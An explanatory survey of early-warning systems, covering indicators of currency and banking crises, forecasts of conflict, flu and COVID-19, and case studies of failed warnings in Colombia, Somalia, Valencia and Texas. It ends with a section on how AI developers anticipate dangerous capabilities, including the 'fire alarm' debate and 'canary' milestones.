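Financial crises, wars and epidemics have happened often enough for researchers to estimate how common they are, which nobody can do for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. But no equations describe them as well as physics describes the weather, so most models look for conditions that tended to precede past cases. Forecasting is also harder because people can read a forecast of their own behaviour and then behave differently.

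### The signals approach to currency crises

In a currency crisis, investors rush to sell a country's money, and either the exchange rate collapses or the central bank uses up its foreign currency reserves defending it. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a warning system that tracks several economic indicators, such as exports and the exchange rate. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

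Each threshold is a percentile of the indicator's history in that country. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator signals in any month when credit growth is in the top 20 per cent of that country's readings. The percentile is the same for every country, but the corresponding growth rate may be far higher in a volatile economy than in a stable one.

To choose the percentile, Kaminsky and her co-authors minimised the noise-to-signal ratio:

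false alarm rate ÷ hit rate

Suppose a country has 250 months of data, and a crisis followed within 24 months of 50 of them. Three possible thresholds for credit growth might perform like this:

| Signal when credit growth is in its highest | Correct signals | False signals | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of months | 20 | 30 | 40% | 15% | 0.38 |
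| 10% of months | 12 | 13 | 24% | 6.5% | 0.27 |
| 4% of months | 6 | 4 | 12% | 2% | 0.17 |

The rule selects the strictest threshold, although that threshold misses 88 per cent of the months before a crisis. For a given base rate, the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio always has the lowest false alarm ratio, so the rule suits a user who minds false alarms much more than misses. Maximising the Peirce skill score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, would give the loosest threshold instead. The missed months are less serious than the 88 per cent figure suggests, because one correct signal in the two years before a crisis may be enough.

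An indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 or more is useless, since it is at least as likely to signal in quiet times as before a crisis. Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one score, weighting each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. She converted the score into a probability by looking up how often a crisis followed similar scores in the past.

### The test of 1997

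In July 1997 Thailand gave up defending its currency, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, used this crisis to test three models that economists had published before it. They set the signals model's thresholds with data only up to April 1995, because an analyst working in April 1997 could not yet have known whether a crisis would come within 24 months of any later date.

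Berg and Pattillo then applied the signals model to 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996, and counted an alarm whenever the estimated chance of a crisis was above 25 per cent:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The model had some skill, since a crisis followed 37 per cent of its alarms and 24 per cent of the months without an alarm. But it missed three-quarters of the months before a crisis. It was right in 69 per cent of all months, while a model that never raised an alarm would have been right in 73 per cent. Raising the alarm threshold to 50 per cent cut the false alarms to one but left only five correct ones.

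Berg and Pattillo found too many correct warnings to attribute to chance, but their test treats each month as separate evidence. A country with a crisis in 1997 contributes up to 20 of the 122 pre-crisis months, so the result depends on far fewer than 122 separate crises.

The signals model was somewhat successful at ranking countries by how severe their crises would be. Its ranking explained 28 per cent of the variation in the actual ranking, which was statistically significant, and it placed South Korea, the second worst hit, fourth of the 23 countries for risk. But it placed Thailand, which had the most severe crisis of 1997 by the study's measure, only 16th, and Indonesia, the third worst hit, 18th. The estimated chance of a crisis stayed below 17 per cent in both Thailand and Indonesia throughout 1996. It was above 30 per cent in Brazil and the Philippines, which had no crisis by the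 model's definition. Brazil did let its currency fall in January 1999, but this was 25 months after the last of these forecasts, so the forecasts for Brazil all count as false alarms under the 24-month rule.

The other two models did no better than guesswork. One of them, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had explained 69 per cent of the variation in how hard Mexico's 1994 crisis hit 20 other countries. It used seven fitted numbers, which is many for 20 cases. With revised data and three more countries, it explained only 44 per cent. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, the best version explained 5 per cent.

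Tornell then published a slightly different version that seemed to predict the 1997 crises well using only data from the earlier crisis. But he had chosen the changes after 1997, so this was not a true out-of-sample test. Other researchers found that his new model did poorly on the crises of 1998.

Even the original results were hard to reproduce. Kaminsky and her co-authors found 12 of their 15 indicators useful, but Berg and Pattillo found only eight useful when they repeated the analysis on the same countries. They also could not reproduce 14 of the 76 original crises with their version of the data, perhaps partly because governments revise their statistics. In a related study, they found that a model in which risk rises smoothly with each indicator generally forecast better than one with sharp thresholds.

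Economists disagreed about whether the Asian crises were a fair test. Many blamed weak bank supervision or investor panic, which the models did not measure. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian ones were not of a new kind, because like the others they struck economies already in distress. Edison extended the signals approach in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and judged that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well, though it had several weaknesses. Alternatives such as credit ratings were no better in 1997. Moody's did not lower its outlook for Thailand until February of that year, and it downgraded the other countries only after the crisis had begun.

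### Credit booms and banking crises

Banking crises often follow years of rapid lending, which regulators can measure long before a crisis begins. The most widely used indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, is the difference between a country's total private debt, as a percentage of its annual output, and the long-term trend of that percentage. If debt is 150 per cent of output and the trend is 144, the gap is 6 percentage points.

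Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared possible guides to how much extra capital banks should build up in good times, and found that the gap performed best. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank safety, the guide for the extra buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points and 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when it is above 10. Between those values, the buffer as a percentage of these assets is

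2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent, or €1.25 billion for a bank with €100 billion of such assets. National regulators may set a different figure. A small buffer, like the lower levels of a graded alert, costs little if the boom turns out to be harmless.

The trend is the weak point of the credit-to-GDP gap, because borrowing can rise above it for good reasons, such as the growth of a country's banking system from a low base. Critics found that the gap wrongly signalled excessive lending in several central and eastern European countries. A long boom also pulls the trend up, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash even if lending has picked up again. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept many of the criticisms but argue that some rest on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose, which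 is to protect banks against losses rather than to smooth the economy's ups and downs.

Economists have tried to fix the credit-to-GDP gap without much success. The statistical filter used to estimate the trend can create movements that are not in the underlying data, as economists at the Bank for International Settlements acknowledge in Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*. The trend can also depend heavily on the year the data begin. But VoxEU's *The BIS credit-to-GDP gap and its critiques* reports a trade-off between how stable the signal is and how well it warns of crises, and finds no compelling reason to replace the gap.

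Credit and asset prices together give a stronger warning of financial crises than credit alone. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It defined a "red zone" as a period when three-year credit growth is in its top fifth and asset price growth over the same years is in its top third. The red zone for businesses is based on company debt and share prices, and the one for households is based on household debt and house prices.

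| | Chance of a crisis within three years |
|---|---|
| Neither credit nor asset prices growing fast | about 7% |
| Household red zone | 37% |
| Business red zone | 45% |

Sixty-four per cent of the crises followed a red zone within three years. This is a much better record than the signals model had in 1997, but most red zones were still not followed by a crisis in that time. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis came in 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms under the three-year rule. A regulator who acted in 2002 would have had five years to prepare, but would also have faced several years of complaints that nothing was wrong.

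Crises can also spread from abroad. In 2007 Germany was far from a red zone, but about a third of the other countries were in one. Taking this into account, Greenwood and colleagues put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37 per cent, and Germany had one in 2008.

The study was retrospective, and its thresholds came from the whole record, including years after the ones it scored. The researchers got similar results with thresholds based only on earlier data, and with data ending before the 2008 crisis, so hindsight in the thresholds does not explain the finding. But they chose the two indicators knowing which booms had ended badly. The record also contains only about 50 crises, many of which struck connected economies at the same time.

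Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who helped manage the American crisis of 2008, have described such crises as unpredictable. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a prediction. Nobody has shown how to predict the month when a crisis will start, but under the cost-loss rule, a 40 per cent chance of one within three years would justify any measure that costs less than 40 per cent of the loss it prevents. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms are implausibly expensive.

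### Separating weaknesses from triggers

Credit growth measures how vulnerable an economy is, but not what might trigger a crisis. Avalanche forecasters also concentrate on the state of the slope because they can't predict when a skier will set off a slide. In July 2026 the European Central Bank published *A SPOT in the dark*, in which Kellner, Lang and colleagues tried to measure the triggers of financial crises. They used a language model to search about a million Financial Times articles from 2005 to 2026 for possible triggers, such as bank failures and wars.

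The language model, GPT-4o-mini, first discards articles that are not mainly about the economy or finance. It then flags those that describe a trigger, meaning an event that could severely harm the euro area within a year, and rates the probability and the severity of the harm from 0 to 3 each. The SPOT indicator is the average of probability times severity across all the economic and financial articles, with those that describe no trigger counted as zero. If 20 articles in 100 describe a trigger and each rates 2 for both, SPOT is 0.8. If five of the 20 rise to 3 for both, SPOT is 1.05.

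SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 crisis, the euro area's debt crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Kellner and colleagues tested SPOT by adding it to a model that estimates the level economic growth should fall below only 10 per cent of the time. They scored the estimates with a measure that penalises growth below that level nine times as heavily as growth above it. Adding SPOT improved the score by more than 6 per cent for forecasts one quarter ahead and more than 10 per cent for forecasts one year ahead. Letting its effect grow with the economy's financial weaknesses added about two percentage points, which supports the idea that triggers do more damage in a vulnerable economy.

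The researchers scored the growth model on the same data they had used to fit it, mostly from 2005 to early 2024. That period contains only two crises that began in financial markets. SPOT also tends to move at the same time as an established index of stress in European markets, so it may often confirm trouble that traders have already noticed.

Using a language model brings a further risk of hindsight. GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, so it may have learned that the worried articles of 2007 turned out to be right. Kellner and colleagues instructed it to use only the article. As a check, they compared its decisions with those of GPT-5-mini, which has later training data. The two agreed on about 83 per cent of articles, and this share barely changed after the older model's training data ended. That is reassuring about the recent years, but for most of the period both models'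 training data covered what happened next, so they could have shared the same hindsight. The rise in SPOT during the 2026 war in the Middle East is better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's training data ended before the war.

The indicator's level also depends on which language model classifies the articles. GPT-4o-mini classified 24 per cent of a sample of economic articles as describing triggers, while the larger GPT-4o classified only 8 per cent that way. The two versions of SPOT were closely correlated (0.85), but a central bank that changed models would have to reset any alarm threshold.

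### Forecasting wars

A well-known claim of accuracy in conflict forecasting comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers that the US government has funded since the 1990s. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published the group's model of civil wars and democratic collapses, which uses only a few measures, including the type of government, infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries. They reported that the model could distinguish with over 80 per cent accuracy, two years ahead, between countries that became unstable and those that stayed stable.

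Because outbreaks of serious instability are rare, researchers often build models to predict them from a sample that contains all the outbreaks but only some of the stable cases. Suppose the sample has 100 unstable countries and 300 stable ones, and the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It raises 80 correct alarms and 60 false ones, so 57 per cent of its alarms are correct. But serious instability begins in only roughly 2 per cent of countries a year. Among 160 countries, the same model would raise about 34 alarms a year, of which only two or three would be correct.

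A list of 34 countries that includes most of the coming outbreaks could still help a foreign ministry decide where to send more analysts, but it would be a poor reason to send troops. In 2001 Gary King and Langche Zeng praised the task force's data but found errors in its earlier work that inflated both its stated probabilities of conflict and its reported accuracy.

Newer systems forecast how many people will die in wars. VIEWS, run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for squares about 55 km wide. Its forecasts have to be more accurate than simply assuming that next month will be like this month. This is hard because most places at peace stay at peace and most wars continue.

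VIEWS organised a competition to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. One score took account of both the size and direction of the change. Johannes Bracher and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a forecast of no change everywhere beat every model in the competition by that score.

The scoring method explains much of this result. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that deaths will stay the same and a 30 per cent chance that they will rise by 100. A forecast of no change is wrong by 30 on average, while a forecast of 30 more deaths, the true average, is wrong by 42. A score based on the size of the error therefore favours forecasters who ignore a substantial risk of war. A no-change forecast misses every outbreak of war, including the one in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which began during the competition in November 2020. For its next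 competition, VIEWS asked for the probability of each possible number of deaths and used the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecasters for including the dangerous outcome in their forecasts.

Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. Recent fighting is a good guide to where more will occur, so a model can score well overall just by listing the world's current wars. For countries with no recent fighting, Mueller and Rauh instead use the topics of millions of newspaper articles. A single accuracy figure for all countries doesn't show how much weaker forecasts are in places where a warning would tell people something they didn't already know.

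### Google Flu Trends

Doctors' reports of flu-like illness take one to two weeks to reach the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the same figures within about a day. Of the three tasks of warning, this was detection, since the service estimated how much flu there already was.

Google's engineers built a flu model by comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points on flu-like illness and keeping the 45 terms that matched best. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms will match by chance, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which also peak in winter. The model underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, but in early 2013 its estimate of flu-like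 illness was more than double the CDC's.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The paper blamed overfitting and changes in the search engine. Google had changed the behaviour its model measured by suggesting related searches and adding health information to its results, which made people who looked up a cough more likely to go on to search for flu. News coverage probably had a similar effect, because healthy people also search for flu when they read about an epidemic.

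Lazer and colleagues used a much simpler method, forecasting the current level of illness from the CDC's figures for previous weeks. Their average error was 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two methods reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information, but Google had used them to replace the official data instead of adding to it. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

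### Forecasts from many teams

Since then, the CDC has relied on forecasts that many research teams submit each week before the outcome is known. Organisers combine these into an ensemble of different models, whereas an ensemble in weather forecasting is many runs of one model. They compare every entry with a baseline that assumes the latest number will persist, with a range of uncertainty around it.

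Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues evaluated forecasts of US flu hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season, but 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble, which combined the models' forecasts, came second in the first season and fifth in the second. A health department could not have known beforehand which model would do best, so an ensemble that is reliably near the top is more useful than its rank suggests.

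Estee Cramer and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the models forecasting COVID-19 deaths in the United States beat the baseline, and that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Deaths come weeks after infections, so forecasters can use recent case counts to help predict them. Cases were harder to forecast. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from August 2020 to December 2021 and found that most did better than the baseline overall. But while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the ranges that should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time.

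Hospitals most need a forecast when a wave of infections is about to grow, but the recent past is a poor guide then. A new variant may have appeared, or people may have stopped being careful, and all the models in an ensemble may miss the change.

### Warnings that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of a hurricane's path, a forecast of a financial crisis, war or epidemic can change the outcome it predicts, because people react to it. If a forecast of many COVID-19 cases persuades people to stay at home, fewer fall ill and the forecast looks wrong. Suppose a model of banking crises raises 100 alarms, and 40 crises would follow if nobody acted. If regulators respond to the alarms and prevent half of those crises, the false alarm ratio rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and the model looks less accurate. Researchers who then refit it to the new data will underestimate the danger of credit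 booms.

A warning can also cause the crisis it predicts. Berg and Pattillo note that if investors all watch the same indicator, a bad reading may lead them to sell at once and cause a crisis. They also expect governments to correct the most obvious weaknesses exposed by the last crisis, so that the next one starts elsewhere. A successful warning system may therefore stop working after publication. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can change when policy changes.

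People may also change the indicator without changing the danger. Low currency reserves are a standard warning sign, but Thailand's published reserves looked large in early 1997 because they left out contracts in which the central bank had promised to deliver most of them later. An analyst who relied on the published figure would have underestimated the risk, even with a model that fitted earlier crises well.

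Epidemic modellers partly avoid these problems by making conditional projections. They estimate what would happen if, for example, vaccination continued at the present rate or if it doubled. A government can then respond to the first projection without making it wrong. But such projections are harder to score, because the assumed conditions seldom match what people do, and an error may come from the assumptions or from the model.

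## Why do correct warnings often fail to prevent harm?

A correct warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In the four disasters below, forecasters recognised the danger hours or months ahead, but many people still died. Several things went wrong each time, though the main failure differed: officials feared a false alarm, donors waited for proof, a committee argued over wording, or alerts came while people slept.

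### A hazard map but no evacuation

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. In 1845 a volcanic mudflow, or lahar, from Ruiz killed 1,000 people and crossed the land where the town of Armero later stood. The volcano was then quiet for so long that a 1985 civil defence booklet covering about a dozen hazards left out volcanoes.

Most of this timeline for 1985 comes from the National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, part of a US study of the disaster:

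| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March | After months of earthquakes and gas plumes, a UN scientist recommends seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan |
| July | Scientists install the first four seismographs |
| 11 September | A minor eruption gets the government's attention |
| 7 October | Colombia's geological institute completes a map that shows mud covering all of Armero |
| 13 November, 5 pm | The regional emergency committee meets after ash has fallen, and asks police to prepare for mudflows |
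| Just after 9 pm | The main eruption melts part of the ice cap |
| About 11:30 pm | Lahars reach Armero |

About 23,000 people died when the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted on 13 November 1985. The geological institute had put the chance of catastrophic mudflows (lahars) at 100 per cent if Ruiz erupted, but it could not say when that would happen. Worldwide, earthquakes like those at Ruiz in August had accompanied large eruptions about a quarter of the time. A one-in-four chance would justify a very expensive precaution under the cost-loss rule, but nobody knew whether an evacuation would last a week or a year. Geologists who climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion.

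The government was unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or the blame for a false alarm. Members of Congress and local officials also feared that people would panic if they knew the real risk. The US team found no evidence that efforts to inform residents had frightened them.

A cheaper plan would have left people at home until the eruption began, then evacuated them in the two and a half hours before the mud arrived. It would have needed lookouts upriver, a signal that residents had practised responding to, and an official with authority to give it. The committee had planned to refine its emergency plans on 15 November, but the eruption came two days earlier. That evening, the committee spent part of its meeting on advice about ashfall, and the Red Cross reported that conditions had returned to normal.

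Colombia later drew up a warning and evacuation plan. According to the National Academies' *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991), it also tried to relocate about 5,000 people from a zone where no real warning would be possible.

### Eleven months of famine warnings

The US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a UN food security unit began issuing warnings about Somalia in August 2010, nearly a year before the UN declared famine in two regions of the country on 20 July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records a specific famine warning in March 2011. By the time of the declaration, the two organisations had issued 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings.

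*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) shows how little effect this had on donors. They gave $309 million in the seven months before the declaration and slightly more in the month after it, bringing the total to $625 million. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) cites an estimate of 258,000 deaths. About half of the victims had died before the declaration.

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning providers. He found that an official who pays to prevent a crisis that never comes can expect personal blame for wasting taxpayers' money, while an official who waits shares responsibility with every other donor. Donors also respond more readily to deaths and malnutrition than to failed rains. FEWS NET had warned in February that poor rains from April to June could cause a severe crisis, but one donor told Bailey that this warning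 was "not useful to unlock resources".

Money was only part of the problem. Seal and Bailey list five conditions for a timely response: agencies must be present, have access to the people in need, have enough funding, have enough staff, and be safe from prosecution. The World Food Programme had left southern Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports of stolen aid. The Islamist group al Shabaab, which controlled the area, then banned it from returning. Under US counter-terrorism law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if al Shabaab took their supplies.

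Seal and Bailey consider politics the key factor, and without humanitarian access even generous early funding would have reached fewer people. But donors were slow to respond to the same drought in Kenya and Ethiopia, where al Shabaab was not in charge. Counter-terrorism policy made the delay in Somalia worse, but donors had an incentive to wait in all three countries.

### Three hours spent on a phone alert

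The floods of 29 October 2024 in Valencia, on Spain's east coast, killed 233 people. Williamson's *Valencia floods* reports that the national weather agency issued a red warning at 7:36 am. Orain (2025) reports that the University of Valencia stopped all activity around midday. The regional government did not send a phone alert until after 8 pm.

The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has reconstructed the delay. Her account appears in Ferrer (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?*, and El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026):

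| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 17:20 | Jorge Suárez, an emergency official, raises the idea of a phone alert |
| 17:45 | Suárez reads out a draft advising people to go to high ground immediately |
| 18:00 | Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible, suspends the meeting to consider the options |
| 18:38 | A technician proposes telling people to stay at home |
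| 19:08 | "Stay at home" becomes "avoid travel" in the draft |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

The alert went out 171 minutes after Suárez's suggestion. The technician needed less than three of those minutes to cancel another message, then validate and send this one. Ara reports that people had been calling the emergency number for help since at least 17:10.

Much of the delay was over whether Pradas could legally order people to stay at home. She doubted it, although Suárez assured her that she could. The regional president's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, urged her not to confine the whole province. He wrote at 20:08 that confinement required a state of alarm, according to a message quoted in a record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house. But the 17:45 draft only recommended going to high ground, so officials could have sent it without settling that question.

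The wording also mattered. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports the judge's view that advice to avoid travel was wrong, because many victims died at home or in garages. Someone on a ground floor could have followed that advice and still drowned. The "stay at home" draft had the same flaw, but the earliest version would have sent people upstairs.

These are an investigating judge's findings, not a verdict. Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, remain under investigation and blame a lack of information from national agencies, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026). A higher court refused to investigate the regional president, Carlos Mazón, and the judge has extended her inquiry until at least April 2027. A German meteorologist told DW that forecasters often can't predict where this kind of storm will drop its rain until a few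 hours beforehand. That may explain hesitation in the morning, but it is a weaker explanation for hesitation after the emergency calls began.

Political inquiries have not settled who was responsible. According to Europa Press' *Les Corts dan luz verde con los votos del PP y Vox*, the regional parliament approved a report that mainly blames the national government, and only two right-wing parties voted for it. Infobae's *El final de la legislatura deja sin efecto las comisiones parlamentarias* (2026) explains that both national parliamentary inquiries ended without conclusions when an early election was called.

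The university needed nobody's permission to close. Closing it was also less disruptive than an order covering a whole province, so the university could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

### Warnings in the middle of the night

In Texas, the weather service sent its alerts without waiting for local officials. At 1:18 pm on 3 July 2025 it issued a flood watch that included Kerr County, a rural area with many summer camps along the Guadalupe River. At 1:14 am on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning, which also went to mobile phones, and at 4:03 am it declared a flash flood emergency. The river rose about eight metres in 45 minutes. More than 130 people died across central Texas, most of them in Kerr County.

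Many people were asleep, and phone coverage along the river was patchy. Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counsellors died, did not allow the girls phones, so their safety depended on adults receiving the warning and deciding to move them. Some people who received an alert may have taken it for another routine flood warning, a possible case of the cry-wolf effect.

The county added little to the weather service's alerts. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send a message through the county's own alert system, and the dispatcher said a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received that message only hours later. At a legislative hearing on 31 July, the county's emergency coordinator said he had been ill and asleep when the flood began.

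*Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025), a review of research on public warnings, notes that people are more likely to comply when local authorities order an evacuation and when they see their neighbours leave. People who get only a phone alert receive an instruction, but nobody comes to the door to urge them to leave.

Kerr County had considered sirens for years without installing a full system, partly because of the cost. Comfort, a town downstream, had sirens and reported no deaths. The flood reached Comfort hours later, in daylight, so the comparison doesn't show how many lives sirens would have saved upstream. Texas has since passed laws requiring sirens in flood-prone areas and keeping camp cabins out of floodplains.

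### Agreeing on the response beforehand

The main remedy is to make the difficult decisions before a warning comes. Aid agencies call this anticipatory action. Governments and agencies agree in advance which forecast will trigger a response, what each of them will do, and who will pay. When the forecast reaches the trigger, the money becomes available without another debate. An official who follows the agreed rule is also easier to defend if the disaster does not come.

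The plan can have stages. Before the 2020 floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, a UN emergency fund used a ten-day forecast to start preparations and a five-day forecast to release the money. Bailey recommends starting with "no regret" measures, which are useful whether or not the crisis comes, and paying for more expensive ones as the evidence grows.

The cost-loss rule can help planners choose the trigger. Bailey cites estimates that early action against a drought in Wajir, in Kenya, would cost $85 million, against $257 million for an emergency response. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action removed the need for the later response, it would be worth paying for whenever the chance of a crisis exceeded 33 per cent in Wajir or 13 per cent in southern Ethiopia. Counting the deaths that early action would prevent lowers both thresholds. However,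 these costs come from a model, not from comparing places that received aid early with places that received it late.

A trigger will still sometimes be wrong. Suppose a plan covers floods that come about once in five years, its forecasts catch 70 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of its alarms are false. Over 50 years there would be about ten floods. The plan would pay out before seven of them, miss three, and pay out about five times when no flood came. Its fund has to cover all of these roughly 12 payments, and agencies need another way to help after the three missed floods.

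Agreed triggers work better for some failures than others. In Valencia, a message drafted in advance and already cleared by lawyers could have saved hours. In Somalia, triggers would have released money but would not have brought back the World Food Programme or changed US law. Seal and Bailey also expect donor governments to resist giving up control over when they pay.

### Why prevention is hard to prove

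When early aid prevents a famine, the warning can look false. The same can happen when regulators prevent a banking crisis they were warned about. FEWS NET and others warned of famine in Somalia again in 2017. This time donors gave aid without waiting for a declaration, and no famine was declared. Aid probably prevented one, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Suppose early aid cuts the chance of famine after a warning from 40 to 20 per cent. Of every 100 warnings followed by aid, 80 would then pass without a famine, but 60 of those would have done so without the aid. An official who acted on one warning and saw no famine could therefore claim only a one in four chance that the aid had prevented a famine.

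A study would need about 80 warnings followed by early aid and another 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting whether aid halves the risk. Famines are too rare for that, and deliberately withholding aid would be wrong. Bailey suggests that warning providers should forecast the deaths and malnutrition that would occur without action. This would give donors a benchmark, though its accuracy would depend on the model used.

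Researchers can more easily compare households within one disaster. In 2021 Ashley Pople and colleagues published an evaluation of the Bangladesh payments, in which more than 23,000 households received about $53 each shortly before the 2020 flood peaked. They compared recipients with similar households that, mainly for administrative reasons, had received nothing. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they also reported eating better and had lost fewer assets.

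This is good evidence that the payments helped, but weaker evidence that paying early mattered. The comparison households received no such payment, so the result combines the benefit of having money with the benefit of having it sooner. Separating the two would require a group that received the same sum after the flood. The payments were also not assigned at random, and people who were harder to pay may have differed in other ways. The study covers only one flood and does not show whether the money saved lives.

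### Depending on one provider

Plans that rely on a forecast also need someone to keep producing it. FEWS NET went offline at the end of January 2025, after the US government froze foreign aid, and agencies that used its forecasts lost a common basis for deciding where to send help. It returned in stages later that year.

The warnings did not stop completely, because the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system, continued to assess hunger. But the IPC used FEWS NET's data in some countries, so the two systems were only partly independent. The IPC also usually works with national governments, and Sudan's government withdrew from it in December 2024, just before the IPC reported that famine was spreading there. FEWS NET could publish without a host government's agreement, but it depended on the US government. That same month, FEWS NET withdrew a famine warning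 for northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel criticised it.

A second forecast provider is most useful if it has its own funding and data, and if no single government can silence both providers. Running two systems costs more, and they will sometimes disagree, which gives a reluctant donor another reason to wait. A plan can limit that problem by specifying in advance which forecast to act on and which to use if that one is unavailable.

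## How do AI developers test for approaching dangerous capabilities?

AI developers want early warning of harms that have rarely or never happened, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. Caine derived a threshold for landslides from records of past ones, but AI developers have no such record, so they test each new model for abilities that could lead to these harms. Before companies began this testing, writers on AI risk disagreed about whether advanced AI would give any recognisable warning.

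### The argument over a fire alarm

In 2017 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself would convince everyone that AGI was close. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. In his view, people in a group hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take one another's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving.

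Yudkowsky expected only ambiguous signs that AGI was approaching, because people can explain away any impressive result. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was partly because AI had improved and partly because chess was easier for a machine than people had thought. Experts can also be wrong about their own field. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In one survey, 352 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing all human work within 44 years under one wording of the question, and within 121 years under another.

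The survey is better evidence than the story about Wright. Yudkowsky picked famous cases in which experts were wrong, so those cases don't show how often such forecasts fail.

Katja Grace (2021), who studies forecasts of AI, replied that people rarely need a fire alarm to act, and often ignore one. In a filmed repeat of the experiment that added an alarm, people sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. Grace argued that concern usually grows through evidence, discussion and a few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early. A summary of her case in *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks that people came to take seriously without any single moment of alarm.

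Yudkowsky and Grace both think that embarrassment makes people too slow to react. Yudkowsky expected the evidence to stay equally unclear until AGI is very near, while Grace expected it to keep building up. Even if Grace is right, public concern may grow more slowly than the technology develops, and she conceded that the usual process did not look obviously adequate.

Grace also suggested that an alarm helps because it is fairly objective. Someone who leaves when a bell rings can defend the decision more easily than someone who leaves because they think they smell smoke. The agreed triggers for famine aid protect officials in the same way. A company that writes down in advance which test result it will act on could gain the same protection, even if outsiders still disagree about how near the danger is.

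### Milestones as canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose warning signs in advance. Experts list the milestones on the way to some major change, such as AI that can do every task better than people, then map which milestones depend on which others. A milestone that many others depend on is a "canary", named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air, because reaching it could unlock rapid progress elsewhere.

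One candidate for an early warning sign is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for new tasks. On Cremer and Whittlestone's map, four other abilities depend on it, including learning continuously from new data and planning when rewards come long after actions.

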